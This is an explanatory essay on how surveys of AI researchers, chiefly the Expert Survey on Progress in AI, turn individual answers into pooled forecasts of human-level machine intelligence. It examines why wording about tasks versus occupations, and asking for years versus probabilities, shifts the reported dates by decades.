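# Pooling expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

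## How a survey turns many guesses into one curve

Since at least 2009, researchers have asked AI experts when machines will match people at all kinds of work. The longest-running series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times among people who publish at leading AI venues. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, if science continues undisrupted.

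The survey team built the curve that this year comes from; no respondent gave it. The team defined the milestone and collected three pairs of numbers from each respondent, each pair joining a year to a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged all the curves into one, and looked up the year in which the average reached 50%. This average curve is a pooled forecast. How much of it comes from the respondents, and how much from the procedure, is less obvious than the headline suggests.

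### One person's answer

The milestone in the 2047 statement is called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. It arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to leave aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, even if no one had put them to use. They were also told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The 2047 date is therefore conditional, since a respondent who expected a world war in the 2030s had to answer as if it would not happen.

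An imaginary respondent in 2023 might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. Joining these three answers on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side, gives the respondent's cumulative curve. Its height in each year is the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. In symbols, if *T* is the number of years until HLMI, the curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), and the respondent has supplied *F*(5) = 0.10, *F*(20) = 0.50 and *F*(50) = 0.90.

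To find a percentile, read the same curve the other way, from a probability to a year. This respondent's 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2073. The 50th percentile, called the median, is 2043, so the respondent thinks HLMI is as likely to come before the end of that year as after it.

It is tempting to read a median as the year in which the forecaster expects the thing to happen, and that isn't quite right. The invented respondent puts 40 percentage points of probability between 2028 and 2043, which is about 2.7 points a year, and another 40 points between 2043 and 2073, about 1.3 points a year. A typical year in the 2030s is therefore about twice as likely as a typical year in the 2050s, and no single year is likely at all. The last 10% lies beyond 2073 and includes the possibility that HLMI never comes. (The word "median" also turns up in another sense. "The median expert" is whoever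 stands in the middle when one lines up everybody's answers to a question, and the answer in question may itself be a median.)

The invented respondent was answering a fixed-probabilities question, in which the surveyors name the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the respondent gives a year for each. Half of the ESPAI respondents got questions of this form. The other half got fixed-years questions, in which the surveyors named the dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the respondents gave a probability for each. Each respondent got only one form, to avoid confusion.

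Three points don't make a curve, and the answers can't be averaged directly because half the sample gave dates for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The gamma is a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero and is determined by two numbers, a shape and a scale. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years, it fits the invented respondent fairly well, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, and 88% at 50, where the answer was 90%. But a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't hit three points exactly, so the fit may differ from what a person said. The gamma also supplies all the values between the points and after the last one, which the person didn't give.

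### From 1,714 curves to one

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. To pool their answers, Grace and colleagues in effect averaged the heights of all the individual curves at each year. The invented respondent's fitted curve stands at 58% in 2047. If we add two more invented respondents, an enthusiast at 90% and a doubter at 2%, the mean for that year is 50%, a probability none of them gave. Repeating the calculation for every year produces the whole pooled curve. In the real survey, it reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

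Three people who had all said 50% would have produced the same pooled value for 2047. Readers can't tell from the pooled curve alone whether researchers are each unsure or are split between confident camps. This is presumably why Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves alongside it, "to give a sense of the range of responses".

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analyzed forecasts from another project, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute known as LEAP. They found that uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people each account for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts. This figure covers all of LEAP's questions, which range from electricity use to AI companionship, so it is only a rough guide to the HLMI curve. Still, a good part of a pooled forecast's width is likely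 to come from disagreement between experts, which makes it hard to read that width as the doubt of a typical expert.

The 2023 plot also has a 95% confidence band around the pooled curve. The band is thinner than in 2022 because the sample grew, as Grace and colleagues point out, so the change is not evidence that researchers had moved closer to agreement. The band shows how far the average might shift if one drew a new sample of researchers, not how far the average might lie from the truth.

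### The surveys since 2012

The average includes only the curves of people the surveyors contact, and the main surveys have chosen those people differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a brief questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Each group has some claim to expertise, but people who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence presumably already think the subject deserves their time.

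When AI Impacts began ESPAI in 2016, it instead wrote to researchers with papers at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends this method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as more transparent than relying on the organizers' own judgment of who is an expert, or on letting people pass a questionnaire on to others. Baobao Zhang and colleagues drew on the same two conferences for a separate survey in the autumn of 2019. They also wrote again to people who had answered in 2016, to compare each person's new forecast with the old one. ESPAI itself uses a fresh sample each round, so a change between rounds can in principle come from different people answering as well as from people changing their minds.

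AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. For the 2023 round, it widened the pool from two venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote to around 20,000 authors. Respondents from the new venues had much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain why the forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023. The questions don't explain it either, since according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) they were nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds.

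Much of the survey's design is meant to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and respondents received $50. Before the launch, the team had test respondents talk aloud as they worked through the questions, to learn how they understood the wording.

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. This is why 2,778 people took the survey but only 1,714 answered about HLMI, and why each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, drew about 250 estimates. Skipped questions explain little of the difference, since AI Impacts reports that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Because questions were assigned at random, the smaller groups still represent the full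 sample, though with more noise.

The newest ESPAI round is already rather old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates its fieldwork to December 2024, and AI Impacts posted the full report only around September 2026. The answers therefore predate everything that AI systems did in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in its title; all had published at top AI venues. (AI Impacts bills this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, given the 2,778 respondents of the year before.)

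In October 2025, Grace described the 2024 survey as very similar to earlier rounds, apart from a wider pool of venues, a few added questions and many small variations in how the team found and contacted authors. The 2024 invitation added a link that let people who declined say why. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people who received the link used it.

LEAP, which began in 2025, surveys the same people in successive waves. Its participants include experts, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the public group at around 1,400 "especially engaged" people, so it is hardly a cross-section of the population. Participants also explain their answers in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these explanations.

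Many of LEAP's questions come due within a few years, so that forecasts can be checked against events. For example, the eighth wave, which opened on April 20, 2026, included a question about when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by a benchmark run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR added a new and stronger model to the benchmark on May 8, while the survey was still open. Anyone who answered after that date could use a result that earlier respondents had not seen, and the pooled forecast combines answers from both groups.

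| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 |
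| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |
| LEAP | From 2025, in waves | Experts, superforecasters and the public | More than 300 experts, a smaller group of superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public |

### Where the procedure could have gone otherwise

Every stage between the invitation and the published year, apart from the arithmetic, involved a choice, and in several cases researchers have tried the alternative. AI Impacts itself tried another wording of the milestone. It asked 774 of the 2023 respondents about the full automation of labor, meaning that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the pooled median was 2116. It also tried both ways of asking for the numbers, then chose to merge the two sets of answers into one curve.

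How the answers are processed is less visible to someone reading the headline. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the processing into two steps, fitting a distribution to each response and aggregating the distributions, and notes that both call for judgment. The gamma is one of many families of curves that start at zero and rise. The team combined the responses by taking the mean probability in each year, but it could as well have taken the mean year at each probability, or the middle respondent's answer. These options are all reasonable, but they don't all give the same date.

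Someone still has to choose which point on the pooled curve to report, and it is usually the year the curve reaches 50%. A planner who has to be ready for early arrival might care more about the 10% point, which on the 2023 curve was 2027, four years after the survey.

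## Asking about tasks or about occupations

The choice of what to forecast is more basic than any of these. ESPAI asks some respondents about tasks (HLMI) and others about occupations (FAOL). AI Impacts splits them at random, so the two groups should hold similar opinions about AI. Yet in 2023 the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

### Two wordings

The table compares the two questions as Grace and colleagues put them in 2023.

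| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| What to ignore | Aspects where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service | The same |
| Feasibility or use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Stated assumption | Human science continues without major negative disruption | None |
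| Questions leading up to it | None about occupations | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

Read literally, FAOL is the easier milestone. A nurse's work consists of tasks, such as changing a dressing or noticing that a patient has become confused. Deciding what to do next and fitting the work together are tasks too. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the nurse's, and the same goes for every other occupation. But machines that can do every occupation might still not be able to do every task, since there are plenty of tasks that nobody does for a living.

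Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already arrived or to suggest that it is close. If HLMI does imply FAOL, the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. In each of the first three rounds, however, the pooled probability of FAOL was much lower than that of HLMI.

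| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two series also show different trends. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely changed while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so researchers appear to have become considerably more skeptical only in the FAOL series. In 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

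The gap also widens as the probability rises. At 10% it is ten years, with HLMI at 2027 and FAOL at 2037. Adamczewski recomputed both curves using the published method (and got 2110 instead of 2116 for FAOL at 50%). In his version, the 20% points are 2031 for HLMI and 2051 for FAOL, and the 80% points are 2110 and 2843.

### Where the 69 years could come from

The year 2843 shows that some of this is extrapolation. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve fitted to those three numbers doesn't reach 50% until about 150 years after the survey, and everything past year 50 comes from the shape of the curve. The exact size of the gap is therefore not very reliable.

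The gap is real, though, because it appears in the raw answers, before any fitting or averaging. Among people who gave a number of years for a 50% chance, the median answer in Adamczewski's tabulation was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The two groups were drawn at random from the same population, and a similar gap has turned up every time, so the difference probably comes from the questions rather than from chance.

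Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). One difference they point out between the questions is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who expects a catastrophe could therefore give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI without contradiction.

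For the missing assumption alone to explain the gap, researchers would have to see at least a 60% chance that something badly disrupts science by 2051. This rough figure assumes that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and treats each pooled curve as one person's opinion. The chance of FAOL by 2051 must then be at least the chance of HLMI by 2051, given undisturbed science, multiplied by *q*, the chance that science stays undisturbed until then. The HLMI curve has passed 50% by 2051 and the FAOL curve is at 20%, so 0.20 ≥ 0.50 × *q*, and *q* is at most 0.40. Some researchers may think disruption is that likely, but that seems unlikely to be the typical view. The missing assumption might explain a few of the 69 years, but probably not most of them.

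The questions leading up to the FAOL question look like a better candidate. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable. (According to AI Impacts, the question about the number of years until AI researchers become automatable was the most skipped in the survey, although 90% of those who saw it answered.) They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. They gave a date for all occupations together only after answering these questions.

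Anyone who has just predicted that their chosen occupation will take 80 years to automate can hardly predict that all occupations will be automated in 30. The HLMI group wasn't given this exercise, so to answer carefully they would have had to think of the hardest task themselves, and there is no evidence of how many did. If this explains the difference, it isn't obvious which group gave the better answer. Naming a hard case may correct a careless first impression, or it may fix people's attention on one hard-to-automate job and push back their estimates for everything else.

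The word "task" may also make people think of something small, with clear instructions and an obvious end. ESPAI uses the word for its 39 narrower milestones, such as assembling LEGO from instructions, and the pooled forecasts gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who sees these milestones as typical tasks may expect AI to be capable of "every task" fairly soon. "Occupation" is more likely to suggest years of responsibility for things nobody has written down. It may also bring to mind physical work, which people who train models might overlook when they hear "task".

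The phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) may also mislead respondents, because it sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works any more. AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, but that instruction is easy to forget when the name of the milestone suggests actual adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly says that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Such a requirement would be a sensible reason for a later date, but the question doesn't include it. If specialists can misread FAOL in this way, some respondents probably did too.

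The spread of the FAOL answers fits the idea that people understood the question differently. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. We would expect two clusters if some people took FAOL as a restatement of HLMI while others pictured a world without jobs or focused on the last occupation to be automated. We would also expect them if researchers understood the question the same way but disagreed sharply about the future.

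ESPAI has not directly tested any of these explanations. Random assignment rules out a difference between the people in the two groups, and Adamczewski's recalculation shows that a wide gap remains under other ways of fitting and pooling the forecasts, but neither shows which part of the wording causes the gap. A fairly simple experiment could test this. One group could get the FAOL question with no occupations before it, another could get it with the assumption about science added, and a third could name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date for HLMI. Asking the same people both questions would also help. The contradiction so far is between two groups, and nobody knows how many individuals would still give dates decades apart after seeing the definitions side by side.

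Another result gives some support to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. This evidence is weak because each respondent judged a single area, and full automation can't happen until the slowest area reaches human level.

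### Same initials, different milestones

Older surveys can also cause confusion because they use the initials HLMI for other milestones. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for their questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, partly to avoid terms like "artificial general intelligence" that people associate with particular camps. Their HLMI can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is much easier to meet than ESPAI's because it leaves out the hardest professions, requires machines only to equal a typical person, and doesn't require them to be cheaper.

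It is also vague, as Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged. "Most professions" could mean more than half of the entries in a list of professions, or it could mean the professions in which most people work. These can come apart. Machines might master hundreds of rare specialties and still be unable to nurse, teach or cook, or they might take over a few very common jobs and leave most of the list alone. (One expert wrote back to object that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is, and needed persuading to answer.)

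The median respondent in that survey gave 2040 as the year by which HLMI was 50% likely. A question about professions can therefore produce a date in this century, even though ESPAI's question about occupations produced one in the next. But the survey asked only about "most" professions, so respondents didn't have to estimate when the last one would be automated.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a third definition in the 2019 survey they report in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which they also shorten to HLMI. It arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast from 289 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

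| Survey | How much of human work | Compared with | Must be cheaper? | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | No | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 2061 |
| ESPAI 2016, FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | No | 2060 |
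| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | 2116 |

In the rows labeled HLMI, the forecast moves from 2040 in 2013 to about 2060 for several years, then to 2047 after ChatGPT. The first shift doesn't show that researchers lost confidence, because the milestone changed from most professions to every task between the 2012–13 survey and ESPAI 2016. We would expect a later date for the harder milestone even if no researcher had changed their mind.

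The surveys also had different respondents. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of the 170 responses came from attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose median forecast was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. One of the groups at 2050 was the hundred most-cited authors, who are probably the closest match to ESPAI's respondents, though only 29 of them replied. Using that group's median as the starting point would halve the apparent loss of confidence, even before allowing for the harder milestone. The 2040 figure is also a median of years, while ESPAI averages probabilities.

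Zhang and colleagues describe a trend toward later dates across the 19 surveys they knew of. Most of the pooled dates in the whole collection fall between 2035 and 2050, while those since 2016 mostly fall between 2040 and 2070. They note that the definitions varied. It is unclear how much of the shift is due to definitions, but even a single group of people can give quite different years for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll in which 21 attendees of a 2009 conference gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that passes for human) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

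The comparison between 2016 and 2019 is trickier because the dates are nearly the same but the milestones differ. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own pooling method, got 2058, and took the small difference from the 2019 date of 2060 as a sign that expert opinion was stable. But their milestone looks easier than ESPAI's, because it allows machines to fail at almost a tenth of economically relevant tasks and to cost more than people. If researchers in 2019 gave the same date for an easier target, either they had come to expect slower progress or they paid little attention to the details of the definition.

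A little evidence comes from the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted, who got the original HLMI wording. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. We would expect this if opinion had become more pessimistic and the easier definition had hidden the change in the main sample. But with only 49 people, the shift isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

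Forecasts are safe to compare only when they use the same milestone, as with HLMI in the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, or FAOL in the same two rounds. LEAP defines its milestone differently from both, so its dates don't extend either series.

### One number or two

The HLMI and FAOL questions ought to have nearly the same answer, so Adamczewski treats them as two ways of asking the same thing and pools the responses. He resamples the FAOL answers so that both questions carry equal weight, even though the FAOL group was smaller. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

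These years don't show the effect of merging alone, because Adamczewski also switched to median pooling and a different family of curves. On the original curves, HLMI reaches 80% in 2110 and FAOL in 2843. A simple average of the two curves would cross 80% between those dates, but the merged forecast reaches it in 2103, before either curve.

His main argument for merging is that people will remember and repeat one number whatever the survey team does, and if given two they can choose the one they like. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles is a tiny sample, but it clearly leans toward HLMI. A reader who learns about the survey secondhand will most likely see only the HLMI date, 2047, and not the FAOL date, 2116.

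Grace and colleagues report the two results separately and give both in their abstract. Merging them into a single year would hide how much the answers depend on the question. AI Impacts says at the start of its summary of the survey that the two questions "got very different answers". Katja Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the organization generally keeps asking questions in several versions, because earlier rounds showed that the version matters, and points this out when reporting results.

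Who is right depends on why the two groups' answers differ, which is not known. If both groups had the same event in mind and the wording pushed their answers in opposite directions, merging them may cancel some of the error. If the FAOL group was forecasting when jobs would disappear, 2073 combines dates for two different events and isn't a forecast of either. If one of the questions gets people to think harder, its answers should get more than half the weight. Equal weighting is also a judgment call, since weighting by the number of respondents would bring the result closer to the HLMI date.

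Until somebody runs the experiment, there is a good case for quoting both dates, since it takes only a few more words than quoting one. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. In a footnote, he allows that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends this much on wording, and might refuse to describe the spread of answers as disagreement. He replies that useful results require some pooling of unlike things, and that the survey team already does this by combining fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in each of its two curves, even though those answers also differ systematically.

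## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also randomly splits the HLMI and FAOL groups in half, with one half for each form of question. In 2023, 837 people got the fixed-years form of the HLMI question and 875 got the fixed-probabilities form. When Grace and colleagues pooled each half separately, the forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years for the fixed-years half and within 17 years for the fixed-probabilities half. This gap is harder to justify than the one between HLMI and FAOL, because both halves read the same definition and the same assumption about science, and differed only in whether they gave probabilities or years.

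### The same curve, read two ways

Asking for a year and asking for a probability are logically equivalent, because both answers are points on the same cumulative probability curve. To be consistent, someone who gives 20 years as the 50% point must also give a 50% probability of arrival within 20 years.

The exception is a person who sees a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives. Their curve levels off at 80%, so no year is a correct answer to the 90% question. They can answer the fixed-years form without trouble. In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form, they could type "never", which the team recorded as 100,000,000 years. At most about 1% of respondents can have done so for the 90% point of FAOL, because Adamczewski gives a mean answer of 1.01 million years, and every 1% who typed "never" would add a million years to the mean.

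Each person sees only one form, so we can't check whether any individual's answers are consistent, but we can compare the two randomly assigned groups. If people are consistent, those who would put the 50% point within 20 years on one form are the same people who would give 20 years a probability of at least 50% on the other. Their share should be about the same in both groups. So if the median answer in one group is 20 years for a 50% chance, the median answer in the other should be about 50% for 20 years.

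### How far apart the halves were

It was 30%. The half given fixed years reached a median of 50% only at 40 years, the latest date they were asked about. For HLMI, AI Impacts asked about 10, 20 and 40 years instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50. The table compares the median answers from Adamczewski's tabulation.

| Milestone and probability | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|
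| HLMI, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| HLMI, 90% | 50 years | Later than 40 years |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 years | Later than 50 years |
| FAOL, 90% | 100 years | Later than 50 years |

For HLMI, the fixed-years half is twice as far from the present at both points where a direct comparison is possible.

The two halves' FAOL answers disagree less than they seem to. The half asked for years put a 50% chance at 70 years, and the half given fixed years put only a 10% chance at 50 years, but a single steep curve could pass through both points. The answers can be compared directly at 10%, which the first half put at 40 years, ten years earlier than the other half. A straight line between the first half's 10% and 50% answers gives about 23% at 50 years, against the other half's 10%, so some disagreement remains. The fixed-years half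 never had to consider a date more than 50 years away, so any 50% date for that half depends on a fitted curve.

The effect is easier to see for a nearer milestone. When AI Impacts asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while at least 85% of the other half named an earlier year for 90%.

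These differences are large, but individual researchers differ from one another by much more. Among the half of respondents given fixed years, the middle 70% of answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that in the 2016 round of ESPAI, the form affected the answers to every prediction question, as it had in pilot studies. In a regression on the HLMI forecasts that held region, seniority, gender and citations fixed, the fixed-probabilities form made the median time to HLMI about 29% shorter. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1% to 49% shorter.

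In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 57%. They ask anyone who cites this result to add that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their models contained many variables, and testing more variables makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Fixed-years answers were later again in 2022, and in 2023 the fixed-probabilities forecast was 50% shorter than the fixed-years one. The difference has been in the same direction every time, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is poorly known.

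The effect did not appear in one survey of a similar population. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. They used both forms of the question, but with calendar dates instead of numbers of years. The median forecasts from the two forms did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.882). If the form made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about 88% of the time.

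### Why the answers might differ

Zhang and colleagues left the cause to future research. The published answers do at least allow a rough check of the obvious candidates.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment on the two forms in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974. One group gave 10th or 90th percentiles for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each one was higher than the true value. If the forms were interchangeable, the second group would have given odds of nine to one, but it typically gave three to one. The first group's probabilities were too low, since events it put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group's were too high, since events it put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time.

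People who have to supply the values tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, cited later work by Thomas Wallsten, Joe Tidwell and others that also documented differences between the two forms of question. But they saw "no clear guidance" in this literature on which form is more accurate.

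If overconfidence alone explained the gap, the fixed-probabilities half would give ranges that are too narrow. Its curve would be steeper than the other half's, reaching 10% later and 90% earlier, and the two would cross somewhere in the middle. For HLMI, however, the fixed-probabilities half is earlier at both 10% and 50%, so the curves don't cross as predicted. It is also earlier at 10% for FAOL. Overconfidence may widen the gap at high probabilities, but something else must be shifting the whole curve earlier.

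The forecasts of subjective experience come closer to the predicted pattern. Researchers on the fixed-probabilities form gave median dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100 for 10%, 50% and 90%. Those on the fixed-years form gave 1% for the present, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A straight line between their first two answers reaches 10% in about 2028, slightly earlier than the other group's 2030, but their probability for 2100 is 20 points lower, so the curves cross as we would expect if the researchers were overconfident.

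The gap at the late end has another possible cause. Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents couldn't choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities form, which may have made those forecasts too early. When asked separately about the chance of "never", the researchers they surveyed gave a mean of 29% and a median of 10%. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no correct year to enter for the 90% question, but must still enter one.

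People may also be anchoring on the numbers printed in the question. Grace and colleagues mention a different survey in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the surveyors asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may be less easily influenced.

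But it seems that this kind of anchoring should have made the fixed-years half's forecast the earlier one. If respondents took the offered dates as a hint about when HLMI might arrive, then 10, 20 and 40 years would suggest that it is only a few decades away. People also don't simply spread the same probabilities over whatever dates they see. For 20 and 50 years ahead, the median answers were 50% and 90% for retail salespeople, but 2% and 10% for FAOL.

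A different kind of anchoring would explain the direction of the gap. Suppose people start from zero and stop at the first plausible answer. People asked for a year would start at the present and stop too early. People asked for a probability would start at 0% and stop too low, which amounts to a late forecast. This would separate the two groups' forecasts at every point on the curve, as in the HLMI answers. The explanation is only a conjecture, because the data don't show where people start. Surveyors could test it by asking for the most distant year or the highest probability first and checking whether the gap shrinks.

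Round numbers certainly explain part of the difference between the two question forms. The median fixed-probabilities answers from 2023 are all round, and in 2016 the FAOL medians were 50, 100 and 200 years. People who double the number each time are probably using a convenient scale more than reporting a detailed belief. When people were asked for a probability instead, the median chance of FAOL within ten years was exactly 0%, though many who wrote zero presumably meant something like "very small".

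Rounding alone doesn't explain why one form gives earlier dates, because a person who thinks 35 years might write either 30 or 50. But it may matter which round numbers come to mind. An easy answer is 20 for people thinking in years from now and 2050 for people thinking in calendar dates, which in 2024 was 26 years away. In the survey on subjective experience, which used calendar dates, 2050 was the median 50% date among both researchers and the public. This might partly explain why the two forms agreed there, although the topic and the offered dates were also different.

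The last possible explanation is that people are reluctant to name distant dates. They may feel silly writing "300 years" but not "5%". If so, the gap should grow for more distant dates, and there is some sign of this for HLMI. Among the most optimistic respondents the two halves nearly agree, with a 15th percentile of 7 years in the answers for a 50% chance and a matching point of 10 years in the fixed-years half. At the median, the figures were 20 and 40 years.

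FAOL is the better test because its dates are much further away, and the FAOL answers fit the idea poorly. Respondents were quite willing to write large numbers. The 85th percentile answers for 10%, 50% and 90% were 100, 200 and 500 years. At 10%, the only point where the halves can be compared directly, the FAOL dates differ by a quarter, while the much nearer HLMI dates differ by a factor of two.

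Skeptics might also have skipped the question rather than give a distant date, which would make the remaining fixed-probabilities answers too early. The most-skipped question of 2023, about automating AI researchers, did use the fixed-probabilities form, but too few people skipped it to halve a median.

### Averaging two groups that disagree

ESPAI's headline figures combine both forms of the question. In 2016, the team averaged over the two because nobody knew which was more accurate. The combined figure falls between the results for each form, and depends on how many people get each one.

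The HLMI medians show how this works when each half's median answers are joined by straight lines to form a curve. At 20 years, the fixed-probabilities curve is at 50% and the fixed-years curve is at 30%, so with equal shares the average is 40%. At 40 years, the curves are at about 77% and 50%, and the average is 63%. The combined curve crosses 50% after about 29 years, but other shares would give a different date.

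| Share on the fixed-probabilities form | Combined chance of HLMI within 20 years | Years until the combined chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40 |
| 25% | 35% | 34 |
| 50% | 40% | 29 |
| 75% | 45% | 24 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 |

Each expert's opinion about AI is the same in every row of this table. With equal shares, the date is slightly earlier than the halfway point of 30 years because the fixed-probabilities curve is steeper, so a small move along it changes the average more.

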